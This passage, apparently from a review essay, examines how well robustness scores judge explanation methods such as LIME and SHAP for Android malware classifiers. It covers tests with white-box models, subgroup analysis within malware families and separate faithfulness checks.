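| Explainer | It picks five features at random from ten equally good ones | Explain the same app several times |
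| Classifier | It has learned two patterns where one would do | Train another type of classifier on the same apps |
| Class labels | Antivirus companies use one name for two unrelated programs | Have an analyst examine a sample of apps |
| Variety within the class | Two variants do the same harm through different code | Compare explanations within each variant |

In the last three cases, S would be 0.5 even for a perfectly faithful explainer. Several causes can also occur together. Fan and colleagues attribute the weak robustness scores to the explainers, but do not report checking whether the forest recognises all the apps in a family in the same way.

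### Are erratic explanations bad whatever the cause?

Despite their decision-tree example, Zhou and colleagues argue that widely varying explanations are still a problem for an analyst, whatever the cause. In their view, explanations that change slowly from input to input are generally easier to understand than erratic ones, whether or not they are correct.

They also measured how well people can generalise from a few explanations. They used SHAP to explain a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the weights scaled to run from −1 to 1. In one review, the word "memorable" had a weight of 0.48. More positive words had weights at least as high only 3.1% of the time, although a reader might expect them to. The expected range had to be widened to −0.01 to 1 to be right about 90% of the time, and from that range a reader learns little more than that positive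 words rarely count against a positive label.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules based on 300 sentences and tested them on another 1,910. The weights fell within the predicted ranges 89.4% of the time. But the ranges were so wide that a weight drawn at random would have fallen within them about 74% of the time.

A similar test would suit malware. An analyst could read the explanations for ten fakeinst apps, write down a rule such as "SEND_SMS is among the top five features", and check whether it holds for the other 742. This would measure the benefit of consistent explanations more directly than S does.

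The reply shows that a low score is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a family from a few explanations, but it does not show that a high score is a good sign. The look-up explainer is extremely easy to understand, and so is an explainer that gives every feature a weight of zero, which Zhou and colleagues use as an example of a trivially understandable but completely wrong explanation. If the classifier itself is erratic, erratic explanations are a useful warning, and an explainer that smooths them out would hide the problem.

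### Does a fixed model settle the matter?

Another reply is that all five explainers explained the same forest's decisions about the same apps, so the differences in their scores cannot be due solely to the classifier, the labels or the variety within families.

For the 448 test apps in the plankton family, LIME's S was 0.874 and SHAP's was 0.214. The gap must come from the explainers, but the scores do not show which one describes the forest better. LIME's S is much closer to what a faithful explainer would get if the forest recognises plankton by a single pattern, but if it uses five unrelated patterns, a faithful explainer's S would be about 0.2, which is closer to SHAP's.

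A higher score is therefore evidence of a better explainer only if the classifier treats apps in the same family fairly uniformly. The apps' similar behaviour does not guarantee this.

The reply is most convincing for LEMNA and LORE. Their explanations of a single app varied a good deal across nearly identical forests, so their low scores are probably due at least partly to the explainers. The reply is least convincing for the choice between LIME and SHAP, which were about equally stable.

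### Models with known reasoning

The most direct way to separate the explainer from the model is to explain a model whose reasoning is already known. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, did this with logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple classifiers. Logistic regression calculates the log odds of a class, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other outcomes:

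log odds = w₀ + Σ w_j × x_j, adding up over every feature j

Here x_j is the value of feature j, w_j is the weight the model learned for it, and w₀ is a constant. Feature j contributes exactly w_j × x_j to this decision, so the tester can compare that value with the explainer's output. Naive Bayes also adds up one term per feature, but with a different formula for each term.

The tested methods were LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other inputs and averages the change in the output. The table shows averages over 20 datasets. Accuracy is the rank correlation between the explanation and the true contributions. For the local Lipschitz estimate, lower values mean the explanation is less sensitive to small changes in the input.

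| Explainer | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Lipschitz, logistic regression | Lipschitz, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.497 | 0.552 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

SHAP was the least sensitive to small changes but also the least accurate. LIME was by far the most sensitive, yet it was more accurate than SHAP and came first when accuracy was measured by cosine similarity or straight-line distance. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are "orthogonal" and should be studied separately.

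"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a comparison of three explainers, particularly as the Lipschitz estimate depends on the scale of each explainer's weights. The accuracy ranking is also fragile. Rescaling the features by their minimum and maximum instead of standardising them reduced LIME's accuracy on logistic regression from 0.497 to 0.15, while SHAP's stayed at about 0.40, although the models' own performance barely changed. But the results show that a tester cannot assume the more robust explainer is the more accurate one.

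For Android malware, a tester could train logistic regression on the 295 features, calculate the robustness score of the true contributions, and use that as the target instead of 1. If the true contributions had an S of 0.5 for a family, an explainer with an S of 0.9 would be hiding differences, and one with an S of 0.2 would be adding them.

Akhavan Rahnama argues that, of the approaches reviewed in the paper, only models with known reasoning avoid the blame problem:

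- Artificial data with a known rule does not avoid it, because the trained model may not have learned that rule.
- Retraining the model without the reported features produces a different model from the one the tester wanted to explain.
- Randomising a neural network's weights may leave some of what it learned intact, so similar explanations before and after are not necessarily wrong.

People need explainers for complex models, but an explainer that does well on logistic regression may still fail on a random forest. Failure on logistic regression is more informative, since an explainer that cannot recover a simple sum is unlikely to do better on a more complex model.

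### Subgroups within a class

Splitting a family into subgroups can show whether explanations differ because of random error or because the classifier uses several patterns. Suppose an explainer has an S of 0.25 for a family with four equally common variants. If the explainer is faithful and the classifier uses a different pattern for each variant, explanations will be identical within a variant and have nothing in common across variants. If the explainer is just noisy, the similarity will be about 0.25 both within and across variants.

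The tester has to form the subgroups without using the explanations, because grouping explanations by similarity would make each group look consistent even if the differences were random. The apps' code or an analyst's notes would be a better basis for the groups. If the explanations split by variant, training a different type of classifier could show whether the split is specific to one model.

Some notes of this kind exist for AMD, one of the five malware collections, whose compilers examined three representative apps from each family by hand. Fan and colleagues compared the resulting descriptions with LIME's top features for three families. Apps in the svpeng family, for instance, can lock a phone by using the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission, which LIME listed. This match is encouraging and shows that LIME's explanations are plausible. It doesn't show that they are faithful, because a look-up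 explainer with lists copied from the descriptions would match them just as well.

### Testing faithfulness separately

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) give more recent evidence that one property is a poor substitute for another. They trained a filter called REX to withhold a model's prediction when the explanation for it is poor. In their main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it passed separate tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility. Stability here means the prediction does not get conflicting explanations, and plausibility means the explanation fits a list of features that should or should not matter.

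Stradiotti and colleagues measured how often a filter ranked a good explanation above a poor one, where guessing would give 0.5. On data about whether people were asleep or awake, a filter based on stability alone scored 0.57 and one based on faithfulness alone scored 0.67. Plausibility alone scored 0.76, almost as high as the 0.77 for REX, which used all three. REX had an advantage because the definition of a good explanation included all three properties. Stability alone was barely better than guessing, even though it was part of that definition. The study did not test similarity within classes, so it is only indirect evidence about the robustness score.

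People who knew football also rated 1,050 explanations of a model's estimates of the chance that a shot would result in a goal, with five people rating each explanation. REX scored 0.64 at predicting whether people would find an explanation good. Such ratings are useful for testing plausibility, but the raters could not see how the model worked. If it relied on something odd, they might well prefer an explanation that left it out.

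For malware, a tester could calculate the robustness score only from explanations that pass a faithfulness test, and report how many failed. In the earlier example with SEND_SMS and INSTALL_PACKAGES, the look-up explainer would still score 1, but the tester would also report that 20% of its explanations failed.
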